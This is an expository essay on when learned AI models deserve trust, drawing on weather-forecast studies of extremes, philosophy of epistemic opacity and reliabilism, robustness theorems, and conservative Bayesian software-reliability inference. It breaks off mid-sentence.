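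The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. The researchers took the training data for 1979 to 2015 and removed every snapshot in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which excluded roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. The removed snapshots made up a quarter of the data, so the researchers also made a control set by removing the same amount at random while keeping every strong cyclone. They trained five networks on each set and five more on the full data. All fifteen then forecast 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure had fallen below 970 hectopascals, which corresponds to about Category 5.

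Networks trained on data that included strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. Networks trained without strong cyclones forecast central pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When Hurricane Lee was about to intensify in 2023, every forecast from this second group had it weakening at first and then recovering slowly to about Category 3. Anyone relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a much weaker storm and would have seen no sign of a problem in them.

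All the networks scored about the same on ordinary weather and weak cyclones. Like the 50 image networks with equal ImageNet scores, they differed only on cases that the usual score hardly covers.

The networks could transfer some knowledge between regions. When Sun and colleagues removed only the western Pacific's strong cyclones from the training data, the networks still forecast intense storms there, and did about as well as fully trained ones on three of the 13 tested. All the training sets also contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. Such storms have a different physical mechanism, so training on the same kind of storm seems to matter more than training on the same pressure.

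The control networks were trained on as much data, so the missing storms are the only plausible cause of the failure. But the experiment covers only one network and one hazard. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same limitation, though they acknowledge that this is speculation.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for the same weakness in networks trained on all the available storms and heatwaves. They divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 244,450 cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 the weather broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. A single heatwave counts many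 times because it breaks records in neighbouring cells.

Over the whole year, two of the three networks Zhang and colleagues tested, GraphCast and FuXi, beat the physical model HRES on temperature at most forecast ranges. All three, including Pangu-Weather, beat it on wind. For record-breaking weather, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every range. The networks predicted too few records, and the further the weather went past the old record, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, and conclude that the networks have a structural problem with extrapolation.

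Two replies from October 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues), point out that a network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that on certain summer days the temperature is equally likely to reach 38 or 42 degrees, and nobody can tell which. The best forecast by squared error is 40. If the record is 41, this forecast is 2 degrees too low on every record-breaking day, though nobody could have improved on it with the information available. A forecaster who always said 42 would look perfect if judged only on those days, but would be 4 degrees too high on the others.

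Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. To address it, Zhang and colleagues added a check using only cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had predicted a record, and HRES still did better.

The dilemma can explain why the networks' underestimates grew, but it can't explain HRES's advantage by itself. HRES is a single run, so in the example it would predict either 38 or 42. If these were equally likely whatever the weather turned out to be, HRES would be right on half the record days and 4 degrees too low on the rest. Its root-mean-square error, the measure that Zhang and colleagues used, would be

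√(½ × 4²) = 2.8 degrees

compared with 2 degrees for the forecast of 40. HRES must have had some other advantage.

### Which data count as the truth

One possible explanation is the data used for scoring. Not every grid cell has a thermometer, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction of the weather. Some use ERA5, and others use ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

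In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice by scoring the networks against ERA5 but HRES against the operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and scored every forecast against the same data. All three networks had smaller errors than HRES on record heat and cold two days ahead when the reference was ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when it was the operational analysis. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) warns that scoring a network against the data it trained on favours the network. HRES probably benefits in the same way from an analysis made with its own physical model.

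The finding about temperature records therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference data. The finding about wind is more robust, because HRES had smaller errors on record winds whichever reference data Van Velthoven and colleagues used.

### Learned ensembles

Developers train newer networks to produce ensembles that represent the range of possible outcomes instead of the average. Wessel and colleagues compared two of these networks from Google DeepMind, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physical ensemble for 2022. They also included a version of the physical ensemble that they had statistically corrected using its errors from 2018 and 2019.

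The two middle columns of the table show how much each forecast improved on the uncorrected physical ensemble three days ahead. The column for records uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't. The last column covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead.

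| Ensemble | Improvement, all temperatures | Improvement, record heat | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | – | – | 39–45% |
| Physical, corrected | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

The uncorrected physical ensemble missed so many records because its range was too narrow. When London broke its record on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than in any of the 50 physical forecasts made 12 hours earlier. The statistical correction widened the range enough for the ensemble to match the networks in the last column, but the corrected ensemble predicted about 39 per cent more records than occurred.

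The table uses the operational analysis as the truth, and developers had tuned both networks to that analysis. Results against ERA5 were mixed, and the physical ensemble gave better probabilities for records at some forecast ranges. The most useful check is against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, because neither network trained directly on them. The networks improved on the physical ensemble's Brier score for records at these stations by 7 to 19 per cent. Their ensembles still missed 50 to 52 per cent of the station records entirely, while the physical ensemble missed 62 to 63 per cent.

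Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat well beyond the old records, using a score that covers both the chance and the size of an extreme. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles' advantage over the physical ensemble grew from 18–34 per cent at the old record to 55–62 per cent at two standard deviations beyond it. This seems to be the opposite of a soft cap, but only 28 cases were that extreme, and nearly all of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Judged against ERA5, the physical ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18 per cent worse than the physical ensemble's.

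For wind, the networks' advantage shrank or disappeared at longer ranges and beyond the record, and one of the four was worse than the physical ensemble throughout. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network behind WeatherNext 2 predicted storm positions better than the physical ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 cyclones in 2025. But it underestimated their peak winds, which the physical ensemble predicted more accurately.

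The best learned ensembles now seem at least as good as the physical one at forecasting record heat, while physical models remain better at forecasting the strongest winds. This does not overturn the result from the withheld cyclones, because a record temperature in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a network trained on global data has Madrid's temperatures in its training set.

### Weighting two forecasts

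A forecaster who has both kinds of forecast can average them. Suppose their errors are independent and zero on average, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 degrees. If the first forecast gets weight *w* and the second gets 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined error is

*w*² × 1² + (1 − *w*)² × 2²

The variance is smallest when its derivative, 2*w* − 8(1 − *w*), is zero, which gives *w* = 0.8. The variance is then 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, and the standard deviation is √0.8 = 0.89 degrees. The combination is more accurate than the better forecast alone, even though the other forecast's error is typically twice as large.

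The benefit of averaging forecasts depends on how independent their errors are. If the errors of the two forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the worse forecast is zero. Zhang and colleagues found that the networks tend to make errors on the same events, so averaging several of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Adding a physical forecast may help more, but it usually shares some errors in its starting conditions with the learned forecasts.

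The weights also come from past errors, nearly all of which are from ordinary days. Suppose the better forecast is a learned one that is 4 degrees too low, on average, on record-breaking days, which are one day in 1,000. The physical forecast is no worse on those days than on any other. The record-breaking days raise the learned forecast's mean squared error only from 1 to 1.016, so its calculated weight falls only from 0.8 to 0.797. On those days, the combined forecast is about 3.2 degrees too low on average, and the physical forecast alone would be better.

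Forecasters could use different weights for extreme days, but they would have few past cases from which to calculate those weights and would need to recognise such a day in advance. A large disagreement between the forecasts is weak evidence that a day will be extreme, because in this example the physical forecast would be at least 4 degrees higher than the learned one on about 37 of every 1,000 ordinary days by chance alone.

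### Hybrid forecasts

Physical models are also partly fitted to data, through their constants for clouds and turbulence and the statistical corrections that many weather services apply afterwards. Some models mix the two approaches more thoroughly, such as NeuralGCM, which calculates large-scale air motion from equations and uses neural networks for smaller processes. *WP-MIP* (2026), a plan for comparing learned, physical and hybrid models, includes hybrids in which a learned forecast guides the large-scale pattern and a physical model calculates the processes within it. This kind of hybrid would suit cyclone forecasting, since neural networks are good at predicting cyclones' paths.

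As a different remedy, Zhang and colleagues suggest adding extremes from physical simulations to the training data, which would give networks examples of events that have not happened yet. Sun and colleagues also consider this promising, though they warn that it may be hard to place a simulated cyclone in a realistic global atmosphere. They are less hopeful about forcing a network to obey physical laws. In their experiment, FourCastNet's winds and pressures were about equally inconsistent whether or not it had trained on strong cyclones, so correcting the inconsistency might not have improved its forecasts of unseen storms.

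### How far the comparison applies elsewhere

Weather suits learned models unusually well because developers have more than four decades of consistent global data and the atmosphere does not react to forecasts. Success in forecasting is therefore weak evidence that a network will succeed at driving a robotaxi or refusing harmful requests, since other drivers react to the car and attackers adapt to a language model's refusals.

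Weather also suits explicit models because physicists know the equations. A carmaker has no equations for what a pedestrian looks like, so it cannot run a physics-based detector next to the learned one and compare them every day. It can, however, borrow the design of the cyclone experiment. Engineers could train a detector without any images of people in wheelchairs, check that its overall score is unchanged, and then count how many wheelchair users it misses. They would learn how badly such a detector handles a group missing from its training data, but only for the groups they thought to leave out.

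## Whether reliability without understanding justifies trust

Forecasters who use a neural network know how good its past forecasts were, but they cannot follow how it produces the next one. Philosophers ask whether a method's past success can justify believing its results when nobody can follow how it reaches them.

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys called such methods *epistemically opaque*. He defined a process as opaque to anyone who does not know all the steps that bear on whether its result is right, and as *essentially* opaque if human limitations prevent anyone from ever knowing them all. Humphreys had computer simulations in mind. If a processor performs a billion operations per second, a person checking one operation per second would need almost 32 years to check one second of its work.

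In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) treat knowing a step of a computation as both having access to it and being able to check it. Someone who understands a processor's circuits could justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", so that program is not opaque to them. A weather forecast computed from physics equations takes far more steps, and by this definition it is as opaque as one produced by machine learning.

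Slowing down a physical simulation would explain more about its forecast than slowing down a neural network would. Humphreys wrote in 2004 that a simulation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. A meteorologist watching a slowed-down physical forecast would recognise air flowing from high pressure to low, but in a slowed-down neural network they would see correct multiplications and additions without learning why those weights give a good forecast.

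### Believing a reliable process

Durán and Formanek accept that most scientific computing is essentially opaque, but argue that belief in its results can still be justified. They start from Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory of *process reliabilism*, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.

The best argument for reliabilism is that rejecting it would leave many ordinary beliefs unjustified. A pedestrian who sees a bus coming is justified in believing that it is coming, even if she knows nothing about retinas. If justification required understanding every step of the process that produced a belief, nobody could rely on their own eyes, because neuroscientists have not fully explained vision.

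*Computational reliabilism*, Durán and Formanek's version, applies this to computer simulations and adds a condition. Goldman requires only that the process be reliable, whether or not the believer has any evidence that it is. Durán and Formanek also want researchers to have reasons for thinking so, and they list four sources of such reasons:

- verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and comparing its results with measurements
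- robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether they agree
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own.

Durán has since extended the theory from simulations to a broader range of algorithms, but some of the support it gives for trusting simulations doesn't carry over to neural networks. Verification compares a program with its equations, and a network that detects pedestrians has no equations defining a pedestrian to be compared with. Robustness analysis is most informative when the models would fail in different ways, but networks trained on similar data often make the same mistakes. Most of the justification for trusting a network therefore has to come from its record of success in validation and past use.

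The reasons for trusting a system need support as well. If a simulation uses random numbers, researchers can trust it only as far as they trust the program that generates the numbers, and they need a reason to trust that program too. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. Formal proof has a similar chain, since people who rely on a proof checker have to trust its kernel.

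### Aspirin, asthma and moles

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the ethicist Alex John London points out that medicine has long accepted treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to prescribe both, because patients got better. London adds that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so demanding explanations can lead doctors to choose a treatment with a plausible explanation over one that works.

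A trial of heart drugs in the late 1980s supports him. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, and the drugs suppressed them, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. In the trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

A clinical trial tests a treatment by giving it to some patients and not to others and comparing the results. A network's accuracy on old hospital records measures only how well it predicts outcomes under the care those patients received. In the 1990s, researchers trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One system produced readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the records because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the rule to send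 such patients home would have endangered them. The most accurate system was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern, and they could not read what else it had learned.

London could reply that the hospital should run a trial of the system and measure how patients fare. A trial would reveal the problem, but it might harm people with asthma. The researchers avoided that risk because they found the problem by reading a rule. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, examine a wider proposal to base the standards of evidence for machine learning on those for bringing drugs into clinical use. One weakness of the parallel is that developers change networks by retraining them, whereas a drug such as aspirin remains the same molecule.

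In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan asks the related question of whether scientists can use an opaque model to understand the world. She argues that this depends on *link uncertainty*, meaning how far scientists lack evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, and not on opacity itself.

Emily Sullivan's "Understanding from Machine Learning Models" contrasts a network that detects skin cancer from photographs with one whose developers claimed it could detect sexual orientation from faces. Dermatologists have plenty of independent evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence about facial features and sexual orientation, and the network may have picked up on grooming or on how people photograph themselves. One network can therefore deserve more confidence than another that is just as opaque and just as accurate.

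This account describes well what background science contributes, but it is incomplete. In 2018, researchers who had worked on the skin-cancer network reported that it was more likely to call a mole malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. Dermatology supports the link between moles and cancer, but it cannot establish that a particular network is responding to the mole. Researchers can find that out only by examining the network's internal workings or by testing it, for example on photographs of the same moles with and without a ruler.

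### The driving test

Sifakis argued in 2026 that passing the ordinary driving test is obviously not enough to let an AI system drive. People assume that a human candidate has a mental model of the world, understands traffic rules, is aware of what other drivers intend and can make ethical judgements in unforeseen situations. A machine that passes has shown only that it can produce a competent driver's outputs under test conditions. Sifakis likewise expects that an AI system could pass the final medical examinations as well as students do, but says it would still lack the judgement and accountability that make a doctor trustworthy.

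He calls what is missing *cognitive properties*, which concern how a system decides. Observers can establish *behavioural properties* from inputs and outputs, but not cognitive ones. If a driver runs a red light, for example, an observer cannot tell from that alone whether the driver did not know the rule or knew it and put something else first.

A driving test proves little by itself. Suppose it involves 40 minutes of driving. By the rule of three, a candidate who makes no dangerous mistakes in that time has shown only that their rate is probably below 4.5 an hour. Nobody would license a driver on that evidence alone, so the authorities must be relying on something else.

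The obvious reply to Sifakis is that this something else also comes from observing behaviour. Examiners do not observe a candidate's understanding directly. People assume that candidates understand the road because most who passed in earlier years went on to drive acceptably. Candidates have also spent at least sixteen or so years among other people, guessing what they will do next. Since people are broadly alike, the record of millions of drivers is evidence about the next one. On this view, the machine lacks a comparable record rather than some hidden quality.

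In *Testing System Intelligence*, Sifakis concludes that experiments on a system's behaviour can never detect understanding. In support, the paper cites the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook so well that people outside believe they are talking to a Chinese speaker.

This conclusion matters less for safety than it seems to. Suppose only one of two drivers understands the road. A passenger is equally safe with either driver unless they would act differently in some possible situation, and testers could in principle observe that difference by putting both drivers in that situation. Sifakis himself uses behaviour in this way when he concludes that autopilots are not rational because they fail easier tests after passing harder ones.

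However, the reply does not show that a driving test is enough to justify trust in a network. Testers can try only a few situations and must infer from them how a driver will handle the rest. Long experience with human drivers supports that inference, but nobody has such experience with a new network, and the next version may behave differently again. Sifakis is therefore right about the licence, even if the reason is this lack of experience rather than the network's lack of understanding.

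Sifakis also makes an argument about accountability that does not depend on anything hidden. People trust one another partly because everyone is bound by the same rules and can be punished for breaking them, but "it does not make sense to put a machine in jail". A court can fine the manufacturer, which gives the company a reason to be careful, but the car does not take the fine into account at a junction. Philosophers disagree about whether trust requires an "extra factor" beyond reliance, and Durán reviews arguments for and against applying the word "trust" to AI systems at all. Reliance may be enough for a passenger who only wants to arrive safely.

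### Reliable at what?

Reliabilists have to say which process must be reliable, and this is difficult. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, imagine a woman named Smith who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. Only a type of process can have a success rate, and the single event in her eyes and brain belongs to many types. Smith is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She is recognising a maple by its leaves, which is more reliable. She is also identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (here, a pane of glass), which is usually very unreliable.

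Conee and Feldman want reliabilists to provide a general principle for choosing the type of belief-forming process. The principle must give sensible verdicts without relying on another theory, for instance by defining the type as "belief based on adequate evidence". They consider everyday, scientific and context-dependent categories, and call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

Engineers have the same problem with self-driving cars. Suppose that a passenger is about to set off at night, in rain, on a route with roadworks, and that the fleet has this invented record:

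| Kind of driving | Distance | Serious errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All roads | 100 million km | 100 | 1 per million km |
| At night | 20 million km | 40 | 1 per 500,000 km |
| At night in rain | 1 million km | 10 | 1 per 100,000 km |
| At night in rain, through roadworks | 2,000 km | 0 | could be as high as 1 per 670 km |

Every row describes the trip correctly. The figure for all roads is the most precise, but it comes mostly from easier trips. The bottom row describes the trip most closely but is based on almost no evidence. For a still narrower description, such as this route on this evening, there is no record.

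The choice of test conditions can change whether a system is judged reliable. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues took computer models of 30 objects, including school buses and fire engines, and turned them to random angles. A standard image network misidentified them in about 97 per cent of positions. The same network is accurate on ordinary photographs, in which buses are upright, but unreliable at recognising an overturned bus, which a self-driving car might encounter on a motorway.

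Engineers deal with this by stating the operating conditions, so they do not need a theory that covers every belief, but they do need a principle for choosing those conditions. Conee and Feldman compare choosing the type case by case to explaining every horse race by saying the "suitable" type of horse won. A company does much the same if it waits for an accident and then excludes it as atypical because of the roadworks. It has to fix the conditions before it sees the results, and have some reason to think the trips it groups together are alike in the ways that affect errors.

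Designed software can fail for the same reason. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, recounts the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket about 37 seconds after launch. Its navigation software included parts that had proved reliable only on Ariane 4 flights. They converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767, and on Ariane 5's different trajectory the number was too large. In this case, though, engineers could have calculated the limit in advance, and Durán notes that formal verification would have detected the fault.

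### Do physical laws escape?

To calculate that limit, the engineers would have needed to know how fast the rocket would fly, which depends on laws of motion that people learned from observation. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no number of past cases proves what will happen next. Anyone who replies that nature has been regular so far is relying on the same kind of inference. Perhaps, then, an explicit model just has a longer record of success than a learned one.

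*Testing System Intelligence* holds that there is "conclusive evidence" for Newton's theory of the solar system and for the safety of flight controllers, but at most statistical evidence, marked with a question mark, for image classifiers and self-driving systems. However, Newton's theory cannot fully account for Mercury's orbit, so it is not exactly right even about the solar system.

A better defence of explicit models is that people can use a theory to work out which changes matter. Take a car that brakes on a level road. Friction pushes back on it with a force of *μmg*, where *μ* is the grip of the road, *m* the car's mass and *g* the strength of gravity. Dividing by the mass gives a deceleration of *μg*, so the braking distance from speed *v* is

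*v*² / 2*μg*

The mass cancels out, so in this simple model a full car stops in the same distance as an empty one. Halving the grip doubles the distance. The colour of the car does not appear in the formula. An engineer can also calculate the stopping distance in conditions that nobody has tried. At 20 metres per second, with a grip of 0.8, the car needs about 26 metres to stop on Earth and would need about 154 on the Moon.

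A network trained on a million braking tests might predict distances on ordinary roads just as well. But its developers could not tell, without testing it, whether a new paint colour or a heavier load would make its predictions wrong. Nguyen argues that theories in the natural sciences extend far beyond the domains in which people developed them, as when the gravity that acts on Earth also explains the Moon's orbit. He finds few theories of deep learning that extend so far. The weather networks that failed to forecast storms stronger than any in their training data illustrate the difference.

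This defence has limits too. Nothing in Newton's laws shows that they fail at high speeds, and the braking formula leaves out overheated brakes and tyres that skim over standing water. But a critic can read the formula, notice what is missing and measure how much it matters. The relativistic correction to a car's kinetic energy at 20 metres per second is only a few parts in a thousand trillion. Physicists have also tested the laws of motion on planets, pendulums and bridges, and these varied tests support the laws more strongly than the same number of similar tests would. Hume's problem therefore applies to both kinds of model, but people who use an explicit one have better grounds for saying when past success will extend to new cases.

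### How much evidence is enough

No amount of evidence removes the chance of error, so somebody has to decide when there is enough. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false conclusion or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence scientists need depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

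The dependence is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a user either acts on a system's output or ignores it. Acting on a wrong output costs *C*, ignoring a right one costs *B*, and the output is right with probability *q*. Acting has the lower expected cost when (1 − *q*)*C* is less than *qB*, which means

*q* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If acting on a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a correct one, *q*, the probability that an output is correct, has to be above one half, and five correct outputs in a row are enough to show that with 95 per cent confidence. If acting on a wrong output is 999 times worse, *q* has to be above 0.999, and the user needs about 3,000 correct outputs in a row. The confidence level is also a judgement about how much risk to accept, and a more cautious user could ask for 99 per cent.

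Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave decisions to other people. Weather forecasters do this when they give a 30 per cent chance of rain. But testers of a learned system must make choices before they have a probability to report, such as which failures to count and which conditions to include, and those choices can make a dangerous system look safe. The people harmed by an error may also have no say. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* includes the public among those with an interest in whether a computer system works properly. It argues that nobody acting responsibly can assume the results are correct, because errors can have serious moral and legal consequences.

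Humphreys argued that a few very serious errors can make an algorithm unreliable even if they hardly affect its success rate. Durán illustrates the idea with a face-recognition system that almost always identifies the right suspect but then accuses an innocent person. He agrees that this is a real challenge to reliabilism, but replies that such errors occur when one of the grounds for thinking the algorithm reliable was inadequate, incorrect or missing, as with the reused Ariane software. He therefore still holds that reliability justifies belief, and sets out conditions under which people should suspend or revise their assessment.

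Humphreys's argument seems to combine two points. The first is that users should demand a higher success rate when errors do more harm, which a reliabilist can easily accept. The second is that a bizarre error is evidence about how the system works. A driver who misses a traffic light in fog has made an ordinary mistake, but an autopilot that mistakes the moon for a traffic light may be recognising lights by little more than their colour and shape. Engineers who only counted that error would miss the reason it gives them to expect others.

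### Why robustness cannot hold everywhere

Some philosophers have tried to work out what trustworthiness requires without relying on any system's track record. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) proves that several reasonable requirements cannot all be met except in trivial cases.

In the simplest case, suppose a heat alarm sounds at 80 degrees and above. Suppose we also require it to be robust, meaning that if it sounds at one temperature, it also sounds at every temperature within one degree. It sounds at 100 degrees, so it must sound at 99.5, then at 99, and after 200 such steps, at zero. An alarm can meet this requirement only if it always sounds or never does.

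Hornischer's example is a network that recognises handwritten digits. If a series of tiny changes can turn a picture of a 2 into a picture of a 7, with every picture along the way still realistic, then a network that is robust whenever it answers "2" must also answer "2" for the 7.

This version assumes that such a series always exists. Hornischer's main theorem does without that assumption and uses four principles instead.

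1. If a system shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
2. Trustworthy behaviour is robust.
3. If a trustworthy behaviour is absent for some input, there is an input for which it is robustly absent.
4. If a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the system's resistance to being tricked into it. (A system can be tricked into a behaviour if it does not show it for the current input but would for a very similar one.)

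Suppose a behaviour is trustworthy and the system can be tricked into it for some input. Resistance is absent for that input. By the fourth principle resistance is trustworthy, so by the third it must be robustly absent for some input. For that input and all similar ones, the system does not show the behaviour but could be tricked into it. But being tricked requires a similar input for which the system does show the behaviour, which contradicts the previous step. So a trustworthy behaviour can have no boundary at which a tiny change switches it on. The proof adapts Fitch's paradox, an argument in the theory of knowledge that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known.

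Hornischer does not conclude that trustworthy AI is impossible. The problem is least serious when the classes are well separated, so that no realistic input lies near a boundary. Otherwise one of the principles must be dropped, and he considers replacing the third with either of two weaker ideas of robustness. The first allows the margin to shrink as an input approaches the boundary. He considers this too weak, because almost any ordinary neural network would count as robust, however badly trained. The second is probabilistic and requires only that the system behave the same way for most nearby inputs. He finds it more promising but leaves open whether it is satisfactory.

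The theorem applies to explicit rules like the heat alarm's as well as to learned models. A car that brakes when the gap falls below 50 metres is not robust at 50 metres. Any system that responds differently to different inputs has to switch somewhere, and engineers who know where can move the switch to a point where both responses are safe. An alarm for a material that catches fire at 150 degrees can switch at 80, because at that temperature it is safe whether or not the alarm sounds. Engineers can likewise move the braking threshold from 50 metres to 60, but if a network processes images of a person stepping slowly out from behind a van, they first have to find out where it switches, which may depend on details such as the person's coat.

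## Combining design evidence with test evidence

An engineer who has good reason to think that a design contains no faults needs less testing to trust it than someone who knows nothing about the design. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if thorough analysis has made engineers 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults, and it then runs for *n* hours without failing, it is likely to run for another 10*n* hours without failing. If nobody knew anything about the design, the same record would give only an even chance of another *n* hours without failure.

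### Assuming the worst about the faults

This figure comes from *conservative Bayesian inference*. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires someone to judge how plausible each possible failure rate was before the test. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubt that experts can do this for critical software. People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do, but software experts see few products and seldom learn their true failure rates. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore ask experts only for the probability that the software has no dangerous faults, and assume the worst about everything else.

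With a probability of 95 per cent, the calculation has four steps.

1. A system without faults never fails. Suppose for now that a faulty one would have a particular failure rate *λ*. It would survive *n* hours with probability *s* = e^(−*λn*), and 11*n* hours with probability *s*¹¹.
2. The chance of surviving all 11*n* hours is 0.95 + 0.05*s*¹¹, and the chance of surviving the first *n* is 0.95 + 0.05*s*. So a system that has already survived *n* hours will survive another 10*n* with probability (0.95 + 0.05*s*¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05*s*).
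3. If *s* is close to 1, failures are so rare that the system will probably survive anyway. If *s* is close to 0, the test would almost certainly have exposed the faults, so a clean record all but rules them out. The fraction is smallest in between, at *s* = 0.784, where it equals 0.964.
4. In reality, the 5 per cent is spread over many possible rates, but this can only help. Take any such spread and replace it with the single rate that gives the same chance of surviving the test. The bottom of the fraction stays the same. The top cannot grow, because the curve *s*¹¹ bends upwards, so the average of *s*¹¹ is never less than the eleventh power of the average *s*.

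The chance of another 10*n* hours without failure is therefore at least 96.4 per cent, whatever the failure rate of a faulty system. If *n* is 10,000 hours, the worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once every 41,000 hours. Such a fault is rare enough to go undetected in the test but frequent enough to cause a failure in the next 100,000 hours.

Strigini and Povyakalo warn that a guess about the faults can look cautious without being so. For example, somebody might spread the 5 per cent probability of faults evenly over every possible chance of failure per use, from 0 to 1. This looks cautious because it implies that a faulty system would fail on half its uses on average. However, 10,000 successful uses would rule out nearly all of those possibilities, and the calculated chance of a failure in the next 100,000 uses would drop to about 1 in 209,000, compared with 1 in 28 under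 the worst-case method.

The same formula gives the guaranteed chance of surviving for other periods and other levels of prior confidence.

| Confidence before the test that there are no faults | Another *n* hours | Another 10*n* hours | Another 100*n* hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 51.6% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

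Most of the 96.4 per cent comes from the analysis of the design. Even before the test, 95 per cent confidence guarantees at least a 95 per cent chance of surviving for any length of time, because a system without faults never fails. The test adds only 1.4 percentage points over the next 10*n* hours, and less over longer periods. With no prior confidence, the method guarantees nothing, however long the test. (The even chance for an unknown system depends on a flat prior, which this method does not assume.)

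A single dangerous failure invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system has a fault, and the worst case is then a high failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, because when a product with a reputation for perfection fails through a design fault, its makers normally withdraw it, repair it and treat the result as a new product.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that there are often good reasons to doubt this, and that small departures from independence can change the results significantly. They add that "conservative" is relative, because the worst possible faults for one prediction are not the worst for another.

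### Earning the 95 per cent

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to justify a high prior confidence. One is for a company to point to a series of similar products, made in the same way, that turned out to have no faults. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its process succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time, the company would need 59 such products in a row, and few makers of safety-critical software have produced that many. It also can't be certain that an old product had no faults, only that none appeared in years of use. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore replace "no faults" with "a failure rate close to zero", which gives nearly the same result over limited periods.

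The other way is to show that verification catches nearly all faults. If programs of a certain kind contain two faults on average before verification, and verification catches 97.5 per cent of them, an average of 0.05 faults per program remains and about 95 per cent of the programs have none. But this requires data on how well verification works, and Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that such data are not widely available.

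When 95 per cent confidence in a system rests on a formal proof, that confidence has to cover everything the proof assumes as well. The three verified research prototypes that Fonseca and colleagues examined all had bugs, mostly in the unverified code around the proofs. Anyone who had put 95 per cent confidence in the whole of each system would have been wrong about all three.

Mistaken confidence can dominate the risk even when it is uncommon. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases in which thorough safety assessments were badly wrong. Strigini (2025) gave an example with round numbers in slides for a workshop. Suppose that 90 per cent of newly certified airliner types have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, but 10 per cent turn out to have a 1 in 100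 chance. A passenger on a new type then accepts a risk of

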